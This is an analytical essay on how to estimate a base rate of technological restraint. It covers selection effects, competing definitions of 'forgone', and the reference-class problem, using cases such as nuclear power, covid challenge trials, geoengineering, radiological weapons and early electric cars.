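# How often are technologies forgone? Selection effects and the missing denominator

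## What would a base rate of technological restraint measure?

Technological restraint means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology that one could have pursued and had some reason to want. Governments have made such decisions about weapons, and regulators, companies and scientists have made them about civilian technologies. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) reports that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, and that a Soviet committee stopped OGAS, a planned computer network that Maas likens to an early internet. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) notes that Italy banned nuclear power, and that nobody tested a covid vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers until several vaccines had already been approved. A technology that stays unbuilt or unused because of restraint is a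 forgone technology, though people disagree about how strictly to apply the term.

Arguments about new technologies often rely on this history. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on artificial intelligence that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that inevitability was one of three ideas that industry witnesses repeatedly raised and senators adopted. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed calls for a pause in AI development with the words "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the situation to a gold rush and gave no count of earlier pauses. Such a count would also be useful to forecasters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast about AI that could match people across most kinds of work, separately estimates the chance that humans deliberately slow the technology.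 Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the leading disputes over AI's future are mostly about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines.

Readings of that history differ widely. Maas holds that the record, though imperfect, contains more restraint than the actors' rational interests would predict, and more than people at the time often expected. He suspects that even his long survey is an undercount, since it can include only publicly documented cases. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that bans only delay them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They think no effort can prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming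 economic or military advantages.

Both readings imply a frequency, but neither essay gives one.

### The ratio and its parts

A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group that had a given outcome. A commuter who wonders whether tomorrow's 8.15 train will be late can look back over 200 weekdays, count 30 late arrivals and start from an estimate of 15 per cent. Here 30 is the numerator, 200 is the denominator, and weekday trains are the reference class. If tomorrow is a Monday in January, the commuter might prefer to count only winter Mondays, and might find 9 late trains out of 20, or 45 per cent. Both percentages are calculated correctly, but the calculations don't show which reference class to use for tomorrow's train.

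For restraint, the corresponding ratio is

r = F / (F + B)

where F is the number of technologies forgone and B is the number built. Both count only technologies that somebody could have pursued, so a perpetual-motion machine belongs in neither.

With 50 technologies forgone and 950 built, r is 5 per cent. If a historian finds another 50 forgone technologies, r rises to 9.5 per cent. If the list of built technologies instead turns out to have omitted 1,000 minor ones, r falls to 2.5 per cent. Because the numerator is small, finding 50 more forgone technologies changes r by about as large a factor as adding 1,000 built ones.

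Existing research supplies parts of F and very little about B. The research group AI Impacts keeps a public list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It includes three cases of resisted temptation that the group has investigated: nuclear power, vaccine trials that infect volunteers, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming). It also includes eleven "plausible" cases that the group has not investigated, among them airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the staff look for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work on related topics. This method suits the project's aim of finding examples worth studying, but it can't produce a rate, because the group didn't draw the cases from a wider list that also included technologies people went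 on to build.

Maas's much longer list has about 160 candidates, though it includes delays as well as abandonment, and he says that many entries need further investigation. Even if all 160 count, r depends on how many technologies people built over the same period. It is about 14 per cent if they built 1,000, 1.6 per cent if they built 10,000, and below 0.2 per cent if they built 100,000. Heninger (2023), who thinks that long bans on frightening technologies are quite achievable, concedes in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that "Most technologies are not banned". That is surely right, but it is consistent with all three figures.

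Choosing the reference class can matter more than counting carefully within it. Nuclear weapons, counted as one technology, fall under B, since states built them and still stockpile them, and Barnett and colleagues cite them as the true test of whether humanity can control a technology. Counting by national programme gives the opposite result. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Both counts are consistent with the same facts, but the cases in the first are technologies, while those in the second are states that all faced the same technology.

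The class of technologies under discussion can also narrow during an argument. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, that the essay's claim starts out covering technologies in general and ends up covering only those that confer a decisive advantage. The rate of restraint could be close to zero in the narrow class and well above zero in the broad one, so evidence about either class is weak evidence about the other.

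### What a missing group does to the figure

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the chance of observing a case depends on how the case turned out. The standard illustration comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate bombers' vulnerability from the damage on those that returned. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), the Center for Naval Analyses reprint of his memoranda, includes an example with invented figures in which 400 planes set out and 359 return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9 per cent of the plane's area but have only 19.3 per cent of the hits on returning planes. Wald assumed that hits land in proportion to area, so the missing engine hits had to be on planes that never came back. Looking at the returning planes alone could therefore give the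 false impression that enemy fire seldom reaches the engines. He calculated that a single hit on the engines brings a plane down 39 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for a hit on the fuselage.

(In popular versions Wald tells the generals where to put the armour. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in the memoranda, although a note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis confirms the reasoning about the missing planes.)

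Wald had two advantages that a historian of technology lacks. He knew that 400 planes had left, so he knew how many were missing, and he had a defensible assumption about where the hits fell. For technologies there is no count of departures. The cases divide like this:

| | Built | Forgone |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | The telephone; the jet engine | Nuclear-powered aircraft; Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb |
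| **Unrecorded** | A tool that a workshop made for its own use and never described | An idea that an engineer or a committee dropped without leaving any papers |

Historians mostly see the top row, which holds the technologies that someone documented. The lower left cell, for technologies that were built but not documented, is hard but not impossible to fill, because the objects themselves can survive. Technologies in the lower right cell were neither built nor documented, so they left no objects, no documents and no users who might remember them.

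The size of the lower right cell can greatly change the base rate. Suppose the top row holds 900 built technologies and 20 forgone ones, and the lower left cell holds another 100. A historian who sees only the top row will calculate 20 out of 920, or 2.2 per cent, whatever the lower right cell holds. If that cell is empty, the true figure is 2.0 per cent, close to the historian's estimate. If it holds 80 technologies, the true figure is 9.1 per cent, and if it holds 480, the true figure is a third.

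Research has largely missed decisions not to build even in AI, a young field whose practitioners can still be surveyed. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, where an organisation decides not to build a proposed AI system, from abandonment, where it stops building or using one. Chappidi and Singh found that earlier research dealt largely with systems already in use. One of the main previous studies covered 40 public cases of abandonment, and most of its analysis concerned systems that organisations dropped after deployment. To learn about decisions made before deployment, Chappidi and Singh supplemented a public database of AI incidents with a survey of practitioners, which is impossible for eighteenth-century technologies.

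### Three different questions

Even a complete table could be misread, because people who talk about how often restraint happens may mean any of three quantities.

One possible measure is the share of technologies that some government, company or profession seriously tried to hold back. This is the historical rate relevant to Blumenthal's remark about a pause, at least on its plainest reading. He doubted that a pause would happen at all, which is different from predicting that one would start and then collapse.

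A base rate could also measure how often attempts at restraint succeeded. Barnett and colleagues make a claim about this rate when they say that efforts to prevent highly advantageous technologies will fail. Estimating it requires a list of attempts that includes the failures, and the existing collections tend to be lopsided. A reader of Heninger's essay pointed out that it has a good list of technologies that people successfully stopped but lacks the attempts that failed. The Mechanize essay includes several failed attempts, such as Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and the American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The estimated success rate would be near 100 per cent using only Heninger's list and near zero using only the Mechanize examples.

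The third quantity is how often a tempting technology went unbuilt for any reason. This includes many cases that nobody would ordinarily call restraint. Chappidi and Singh sort the reasons for not building or for abandoning AI systems into six groups, only one of which is ethical concerns. Others include a shortage of money or expertise, trouble collecting data, and a change in the organisation's priorities. Maas's survey also includes delays that nobody decided on. The flying shuttle arrived only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier.

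A hypothetical history shows how much the answers can differ. Out of 1,400 technologies that somebody could have pursued and had reason to want, people tried to hold back 50 and succeeded with 20. Another 400 went unbuilt because of cost, neglect or similar reasons, without anyone trying to hold them back. People built the other 980, including the 30 on which restraint failed.

| Quantity | Cases counted | Result |
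|---|---|---|
| Restraint tried | 50 of the 1,000 built or forgone | 5% |
| Restraint held, once tried | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| The ratio r | 20 of the 1,000 built or forgone | 2% |
| Unbuilt for any reason | 420 of 1,400 | 30% |

The ratio r is the product of the first two figures (5 per cent × 40 per cent = 2 per cent) and excludes the 400. An optimist who quotes 40 per cent and a pessimist who quotes 2 per cent could agree about each of the 1,400 technologies. Which figure is useful depends on who is asking. A legislature that has decided to attempt a ban needs something like the 40 per cent. A forecaster who doesn't know whether anyone will attempt one needs r, and an investor who only cares whether a product will exist needs the last row.

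Real cases are harder to assign to these rows than invented ones. Korzekwa puts the potential benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but the benefit would go to the world at large, and he is unsure how much any one actor could have captured. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that geoengineering, nuclear power and the vaccine trials show strong resistance to temptation. If no government or company stood to gain much from going ahead, there was little temptation to resist, and the case moves from F to the 400.

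## What counts as a forgone technology?

The numerator, the number of forgone technologies, depends on how a researcher defines "forgone". One researcher could reasonably count geoengineering as forgone, for example, while another could count it as a technology in its early stages. According to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), geoengineering work had so far consisted of modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments. Development has hardly begun, and no government has attempted deployment.

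Most disagreements about what counts as a forgone technology come down to five choices. The researcher has to decide which stage counts (research, development or deployment), who has to hold back (one company, one country or the whole world), for how long, and whether they have to stop or only slow down. The last choice is which motives qualify: concern for other people, cost, a rival technology, or a belief that the technology wouldn't work.

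### Two working definitions

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. His list of candidate cases is much broader than that. Part of it consists of delays, some of them centuries long, for which he gives six kinds of reason:

- Nobody noticed an easy opportunity.
- Inventors and investors were unsure whether the technology was legal. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
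- Local tastes ran against it.
- A government forbade it. His example is a 250-year firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan, which may never have existed in the form usually described.
- Officials fought among themselves, as in India's nuclear weapons programme.
- Earlier choices had already drawn money and attention elsewhere.

Only the government ban clearly fits his own definition. In most of the others nobody decided that the technology should stay unbuilt.

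The rest of Maas's list covers technologies that people chose not to pursue or chose to abandon, again for many reasons. Treaties ended American weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. Conflicts of interest within the state elite ended the development of French hovertrains, which rode on a cushion of air. In the early 1990s the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

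The Resisted Technological Temptations Project at AI Impacts uses a much narrower test. It collects situations in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. Such concerns include ethical objections, risks to people who have no recourse, and risks that the decision-maker doesn't believe in. A company that thinks its reactor design is perfectly safe but abandons it because other people disagree therefore still qualifies.

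A technology dropped because of cost, technical doubt or rivalry doesn't count as forgone. AI Impacts keeps a separate list of other cases in which actors seem to have passed up something in their own interest. That list includes Excalibur, a planned missile defence that would have used a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers. Maas puts Excalibur among the projects that the United States declined to pursue because of risks and treaty commitments. Maas and AI Impacts thus disagree about the motive, though AI Impacts says that it hasn't investigated the case.

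The staff at AI Impacts choose a promising candidate from their pool and work through a set of questions about it, including how much value the actors gave up and why. Choosing promising candidates makes sense for learning how restraint works, but it probably means that the three finished cases are among the clearest on the list. They are therefore weak evidence of how many of the eleven uninvestigated candidates would qualify under the same scrutiny.

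### What the three investigated cases were worth

AI Impacts gives these estimates, each to the nearest power of ten:

| Case | Who held back | Value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers (challenge trials) | Drug companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid-19 |

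These calculations are rough and depend on what the technology would have replaced. The nuclear power study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), supposes that reactors built under lighter regulation had supplied a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If those reactors replaced coal at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 deaths from air pollution. If they replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be marginal and the country would avoid about 2,000 deaths.

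Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a second estimate for challenge trials, from a study which found that they would have brought covid vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. At ten years of life lost per death (an assumed round number), that is 72,000 to 576,000 deaths averted, not far from AI Impacts' range.

All of these are benefits to society, whereas the definition concerns what the actor could have expected to capture. The gap is largest for geoengineering. A companion study from AI Impacts, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), assesses the gains to possible actors. A large country might gain on the order of $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global benefit. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and the gain to an oil company looks marginal.

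In his 2023 review for AI Impacts, later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa raises the same doubt about the other two cases. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been better public health, which companies can't charge for. Pfizer and Moderna might have gained little by finishing their vaccines two months earlier, since demand wasn't changing that quickly. But he also notes that drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions a year, and that some public bodies exist to produce benefits like public health. He can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

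### Stage, scope, duration and completeness

Whether geoengineering counts as forgone depends on whether we mean research, outdoor experiments or deployment. According to AI Impacts, a taboo held publication down to one or two papers a year before 2006. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Since 2010, opponents have stopped two attempts to run outdoor experiments on stratospheric aerosols, the most discussed method. No country has tried to deploy it. A list of forgone research would have included geoengineering in 2005 and dropped it by 2009, while a list of forgone deployments would have included it throughout.

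Scope matters most for nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990 after a referendum. AI Impacts therefore calls nuclear power a resisted temptation for some countries and not for others. As with nuclear weapons, the count depends on the unit. Nuclear power adds nothing to F if a technology counts as forgone only when the whole world abstains, but it adds one for each abstaining country if countries are counted separately.

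Whether Covid-19 challenge trials count as forgone may depend on whose decisions are considered, even within a single year. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) recounts three major efforts to set up such trials in 2020 and 2021. Some institutions were evidently willing to pursue them while the vaccine makers did without them.

How long does a technology have to wait before it counts? The delays in the two collections run from about a month, Korzekwa's minimum for what challenge trials might have saved, to the five thousand years that weavers went without the flying shuttle. Political decisions can also reverse. A German coalition decided around the turn of the century to phase out nuclear power, Angela Merkel's government undid the decision, and in 2011 the same government reinstated it after the Fukushima accident. Japan shut down all its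 reactors after Fukushima and later restarted some of them. A researcher who drew up the list while they were off would have had good reason to include Japan. (The same problem affects every technology that is merely unbuilt so far.)

Very few of the cases are complete stops. American reactors still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, but of those that companies had begun since 1978, only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished or nearing completion by 2023. Challenge trials were rare before covid, but Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. Geoengineering has not been completely avoided either. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how a startup called Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022, hoping they would burst and release the gas, cooling the planet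 a little.

Some researchers count a technology as forgone even if it was only slowed. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies whose progress or uptake looks drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her test for motive is close to AI Impacts'. The list includes fracking, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

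### Why did they stop?

Motive is the hardest of the five choices to apply, because the evidence is usually mixed and people reinterpret it later. Maas worries in particular that when a state gives up a promising technology over risk, cost or moral concern, later observers will wrongly assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. A historian may also make the opposite mistake by finding moral objections in the files and concluding that they caused a decision that a shortage of materials had already settled.

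Radiological weapons, or "death dust", show how hard it is to choose between the two readings. They scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, examines programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq, and a less certain one in Egypt. At least three states tested such weapons, but there is no evidence that any state deployed them.

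King (2022), in *A weapon too far*, uses archival records to trace the British programme. In 1943 officials thought of radioactive dust as a comparatively humane weapon, because civilians could leave a contaminated area before the dose killed them. That view became harder to hold after Hiroshima. In 1949 William Marley, a scientist at the Harwell atomic research establishment, stressed the weapon's political and moral drawbacks as well as its military ones in an assessment. His director, John Cockcroft, judged the dust "about as effective as mustard gas", which was easier to make and store. In October 1953 an official paper concluded that, at existing levels of production, Britain's reactors could never supply enough material to contaminate more than a very small area. The Chiefs of Staff dropped the idea the following month. They considered it a poor substitute for chemical weapons and a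 drain on the atomic bomb programme.

To decide which motive to enter for Britain, a coder can remove each reason in turn and ask whether the decision would have stood. Without the moral objections, Britain would still have lacked the material and would still have had chemical weapons that worked better. The outcome without the technical objections is less clear. But Britain had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and was experimenting with nerve agents, so moral objections alone seem unlikely to have stopped it.

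The larger programmes ended in much the same way. Three of the book's authors told Kaplan, in an article also titled *Death Dust*, that the American and Soviet weapons proved hard to produce and maintain, that they seemed less useful than chemical and nuclear arms, and that neither side much feared the other's. Health and safety also played a part in the Soviet decision, though Potter and colleagues rank it below the other causes. They find that no single theory explains all five programmes. Akhtar's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Death dust*, emphasises bureaucratic infighting. On this evidence, radiological weapons belong on Maas's list and probably fail AI Impacts' test. They are also an odd case of restraint, because the states involved gave them up largely in favour of other terrible weapons.

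Another complication is that restraint can itself make a technology unviable. An American electricity company that declined to order a reactor in 1990 could truthfully have given cost as its reason, but AI Impacts traces much of that cost to increasingly strict safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. The study doesn't settle whether anti-nuclear campaigners intended this or the regulator just had no incentive to see plants built. Korzekwa adds that because companies built so few reactors, they never learned to build them cheaply. He sees a similar circle in geoengineering, where opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. If one coder enters "cost" for American nuclear power and another enters "public fear", they may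 be describing different points in the same chain of events.

### The electric car

It isn't clear that anyone held back on early electric cars. In 1900 electric, steam and petrol cars were all serious contenders in the United States, and within a decade petrol had won. Maas attributes this to local culture, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted cars for touring. One commenter on the essay found that deeply implausible and thought batteries were the obvious explanation, since their energy density had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, since people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need cranking by hand.

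Economic historians have found evidence for a third explanation, the slow spread of the electricity grid. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 passenger car models to estimate what drove manufacturers' choice of engine, and found that the grid had a key effect. They estimate that if the grid had arrived 15 or 20 years earlier, it would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary on the study, puts electric cars' possible market share at 68 to 79 per cent with a grid twenty years earlier. These figures come from simulating a history that didn't happen, so they are less certain than they look, but they suggest that the outcome was open.

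The same research weakens the argument from batteries. In *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, published in Scientific American, Taalbi and Nielsen write that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not more for the performance they offered, and that in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. Being small and light helped the cars go that far. That range would have been ample in town, but not for touring the countryside.

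Some historians also defend a cultural explanation. Mom (1997) argues from archives in Europe and America that the failure needs a separate explanation for each period, place and type of vehicle. A reviewer of his later book on the subject, in the *American Historical Review*, understood Mom to say that the failure "was not technical but cultural". Maas's explanation therefore has more support among historians than the commenter allowed, although it is probably incomplete.

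The electric car counts as a delayed technology at most, regardless of the dispute over whether taste, batteries or the grid held it back. Manufacturers built electric cars, most buyers chose something else, and nobody decided that the country should do without them.

### Twelve cases under four definitions

To see how much the definition matters, one can take twelve cases from the two collections and code them under four definitions. Each definition adds a condition to the one before:

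1. *Any shortfall.* People could have had the technology, or had it sooner or more widely, and for whatever reason did not.
2. *Chosen.* Some actor deliberately declined, stopped or restricted it.
3. *For others' sake.* The actor could also expect substantial value, and held back mainly over harm to others. This is close to AI Impacts' test.
4. *Worldwide.* In addition, nobody anywhere has put the technology to use so far.

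The coding is illustrative, and a specialist in any of these cases might change a row. A question mark shows a doubtful call.

| Case | Any shortfall | Chosen | For others' sake | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle | yes | no | no | no |
| Early electric cars | yes | no | no | no |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | yes | no? | no | no |
| OGAS, the Soviet computer network | yes | yes | no | no |
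| Radiological weapons | yes | yes | no? | no? |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | yes | yes | no? | no? |
| Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | yes | yes | no? | no? |
| Excalibur | yes | yes | no? | no? |
| Nuclear power | yes | yes | yes? | no |
| Covid challenge trials | yes | yes | yes? | no |
| Genetic engineering of humans | yes | yes | yes? | no? |
| Geoengineering | yes | yes | yes? | yes? |
| **Count** | **12** | **9** | **4** | **1** |

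Several of the doubtful cases could be classified either way. The investors who stayed out of sawmills made a choice, but they wrongly believed that the law required it. Maas cites both risk and cost as reasons for abandoning nuclear-powered aircraft, and gives no reason for abandoning Teller's bomb. It isn't obvious that anyone except Teller wanted the bomb, and if nobody else did, there was no temptation to resist. The actors in the geoengineering and challenge trial cases may have had little to gain, which is the problem Korzekwa raised.

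Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power through open political decisions, but whether it counts as a "yes" in the third column depends on who the actor is, because the definition requires that the feared harm would fall on somebody else. It would if the actor is an Italian electricity company. If the actor is the Italian electorate, the people who voted against reactors would have lived near them, and they were at least partly protecting themselves.

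In the last column, genetic engineering of humans narrowly fails because, as Grace mentions, someone in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it. Geoengineering narrowly passes if a few balloons of sulphur dioxide don't count as use. Resolving every doubtful call in favour of restraint would give counts of 12, 10, 8 and 6, and resolving them all the other way would give 12, 9, 0 and 0.

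The choice of definition has a large effect on the base rate, r. Suppose that people also built 100 other technologies. Under the loosest definition, r is 12 out of 112, or 10.7 per cent. Under the strictest, only geoengineering stays in the numerator. The six cases that people eventually used (the shuttle, the electric car, the sawmill, nuclear power, challenge trials and genetic engineering) count as built, and the other five are left out of the ratio, so r is 1 out of 107, or 0.9 per cent. The condition about motive removes the most cases, five of the nine that remained, but eight of the twelve entries in its column have a question mark.

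## Which technologies belong in the denominator?

The figure of 100 built technologies, which was compared with those twelve cases, was only an assumption. Even a historian with perfect records would have to decide which technologies to count in the denominator, and the list of candidates has no natural limit.

### Counting possible machines

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, observes that the number of potential machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. A parts catalogue shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. Someone who picks three different parts from a catalogue of 100 has

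(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700

possible selections. Picking four parts gives 3.9 million, and allowing any number of parts gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰, before anyone has decided how to connect them.

Suppose people have built 1,000 of the three-part machines and deliberately refused to build 20. Then 99.4 per cent of the possible machines are unbuilt, but people refused only about one in 8,000. Neither figure is a useful guide to restraint, because nearly all the unbuilt machines are combinations that nobody thought of or would have wanted. The ratio r excludes those combinations, but it is useful only if researchers can tell refused machines from ignored ones and have a rule for which built things to count.

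Patents give a rough idea of the real numbers. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that examiners assign to the technologies behind each invention. When there were 10,000 codes, inventors had used roughly 10,000 of about a million possible combinations, or 1 per cent. There are now about 161,000 codes, which would give 13 billion pairs. Youn and colleagues point out that many combinations would be useless, such as an espresso-making toothbrush. They also find that about 40 per cent of new patents reuse a combination already patented, far more than a random search would produce. Inventors evidently concentrate on a few promising areas, so most of the unused combinations are not technologies that anyone was tempted to develop.

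Sandberg raises the point about unbuilt machines, which he calls an "uninteresting complaint", while discussing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. The conjecture holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. There are far fewer such capabilities than there are machines. For example, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer, so they are three technologies but arguably one capability.

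Counting capabilities instead of technologies makes the denominator more manageable, but it also removes cases from the numerator. A country that closes its nuclear reactors and burns gas has given up a technology but kept the capability to generate electricity, so it wouldn't count as a forgone case. Someone still has to decide which capabilities are important.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the general version of this difficulty the reference class problem. A proposed technology might at once be a weapon, a government project, an expensive piece of engineering and something that frightens voters. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and each class may have a different rate of restraint, so it is unclear which rate to use as the probability that people will forgo the technology.

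Many philosophers regard this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as frequency within a class. Rival accounts treat probability as a logical relation, a physical tendency or a degree of belief, among other things. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that these accounts either face their own version of the problem or escape it by offering little guidance about what to believe.

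Hájek argues that probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability of restraint" is incomplete without one, just as "the distance to Paris" is incomplete without a starting point. A rate of 2 per cent among all technologies and a rate of 40 per cent among frightening weapons could therefore both be correct. Hájek treats which rate a person should act on as a separate question, and concedes that his argument leaves it open.

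One traditional rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For restraint, a class becomes too small for reliable statistics almost as soon as it is narrowed. A class such as "expensive weapons that frightened the public and that only one government could build" may have three members.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the reference class problem across many simultaneous predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of policies can check which groupings of customers predict claims, whereas somebody forecasting the fate of a single technology can't run that check.

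### Cases where the outcome was possible

Political scientists who study revolutions have also had to choose among many non-events, since almost every country in almost every year has no revolution. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes that researchers select negative cases only where the outcome was possible. A later article by the same authors, *A Tale of Two Cultures*, describes the negative cases as potentially almost infinite, and says that the outcome was impossible in most of those where every supposed cause is missing. It gives the example of Theda Skocpol's study, which compares three social revolutions with six cases where none occurred.

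The principle excludes different technologies depending on which outcome the researcher is studying. If the outcome is building, it removes technologies that could not have been built, such as perpetual-motion machines, or nuclear reactors in 1850. If the outcome is restraint, it removes built technologies that nobody had any reason to refuse, such as the paper clip. This second exclusion can change the rate a great deal. With 50 technologies forgone and 1,000 built, r is 4.8 per cent. If only 100 of the built ones ever met a serious objection, and the researcher drops the other 900, r rises to 33 per cent.

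However, a researcher needs a theory of what makes restraint possible before using the principle, and that is what people disagree about. Someone convinced that nobody can hold back a decisive technology would have to exclude all decisive technologies, because that person considers restraint impossible for them. The measured rate of restraint would probably go up, but it would not cover the technologies that person cares about most.

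The principle also comes from research with different aims. *Negative Case Selection* notes that the principle suits theories built on types or Boolean logic better than probabilistic ones. An irrelevant case mostly wastes the researcher's time in a comparison of revolutions, but in a denominator it changes the base rate. And the principle can only sort cases that somebody has already found. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, calls it a big assumption that researchers know the universe of cases in advance, even for subjects like protests and new political parties. Decisions not to build something are surely harder to list than protests.

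### Four rules of admission

In practice people who argue about restraint tend to use one of four rules, usually without stating it.

The widest rule admits anything physically possible. Nobody could write out the resulting list, for the reasons above.

A narrower rule includes anything that somebody seriously proposed. A historian could at least begin that list, but "seriously" is hard to define. Sandberg mentions that Leonardo da Vinci envisioned flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and it isn't clear whether a Renaissance sketch counts as a proposal.

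Counting only technologies that had a funded programme makes the cases much easier to check, because budgets leave records. But it misses the earliest refusals, where people turned an idea down before spending any money on it.

The narrowest of the four includes only technologies that offer a large and irreplaceable advantage. It comes closest to the cases that worry forecasters, but it requires estimating how valuable an unbuilt technology would have been.

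The table divides the twelve cases from the previous section by four invented denominators. The denominators include technologies that were never built because of cost or neglect, so each rate is a share of everything the rule admits. The last two columns also apply the rule to the twelve cases.

| Rule | Invented denominator | Rate with all 12 | Cases that pass | Rate with those only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
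| Physically possible | 161,700 | 0.007% | 12 | 0.007% |
| Seriously proposed | 2,000 | 0.60% | 11 | 0.55% |
| Funded programme | 200 | 6% | 9 | 4.5% |
| Large, irreplaceable advantage | 20 | 60% | 0 to 2 | 0 to 10% |

With all twelve cases in the numerator, the highest rate is about 8,000 times the lowest. The 60 per cent is a mistake, though one that is easy to make with a ready-made list of forgone technologies. Most of the twelve would never have got into the narrowest class. Death dust had mustard gas as a substitute, and drug companies could test covid vaccines without deliberately infecting anyone. Geoengineering and the genetic engineering of humans are the likeliest to qualify, and both are arguable. The flying shuttle drops out of the "seriously proposed" row because nobody seems to have proposed it during the millennia when weavers went without. English sawmills and Teller's bomb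 drop out for lack of a funded programme. (The count of nine is generous about what a programme is.)

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the only technology for which researchers have compiled something like a full list of the states that might have pursued it. The figures count states rather than technologies, so they can't be used as r.

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Even this careful coding leaves some uncertainty, and another published summary of the paper puts the number of launched programmes at 16. Maas's range in Verfassungsblog was 31 to 38. The ten acquirers are easier to agree on. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* lists eight states that had tested weapons by 2006, along with Israel, which most observers regard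 as nuclear-armed, and South Africa, which built a small arsenal in the 1980s and later dismantled it.

There is no agreed list of states that could build a nuclear bomb. A rough substitute is the 31 states that ran nuclear power stations in 2025. They include eight of the ten states that have acquired the bomb, all except Israel and North Korea.

| Denominator | States | Never acquired weapons | Share |
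|---|---|---|---|
| Launched a programme | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Explored or considered one (Bleek) | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Undertook or considered one (top of Maas's range) | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| Run nuclear power stations | 31 | 23 | 74% |
| All members of the United Nations | 193 | 183 | 95% |

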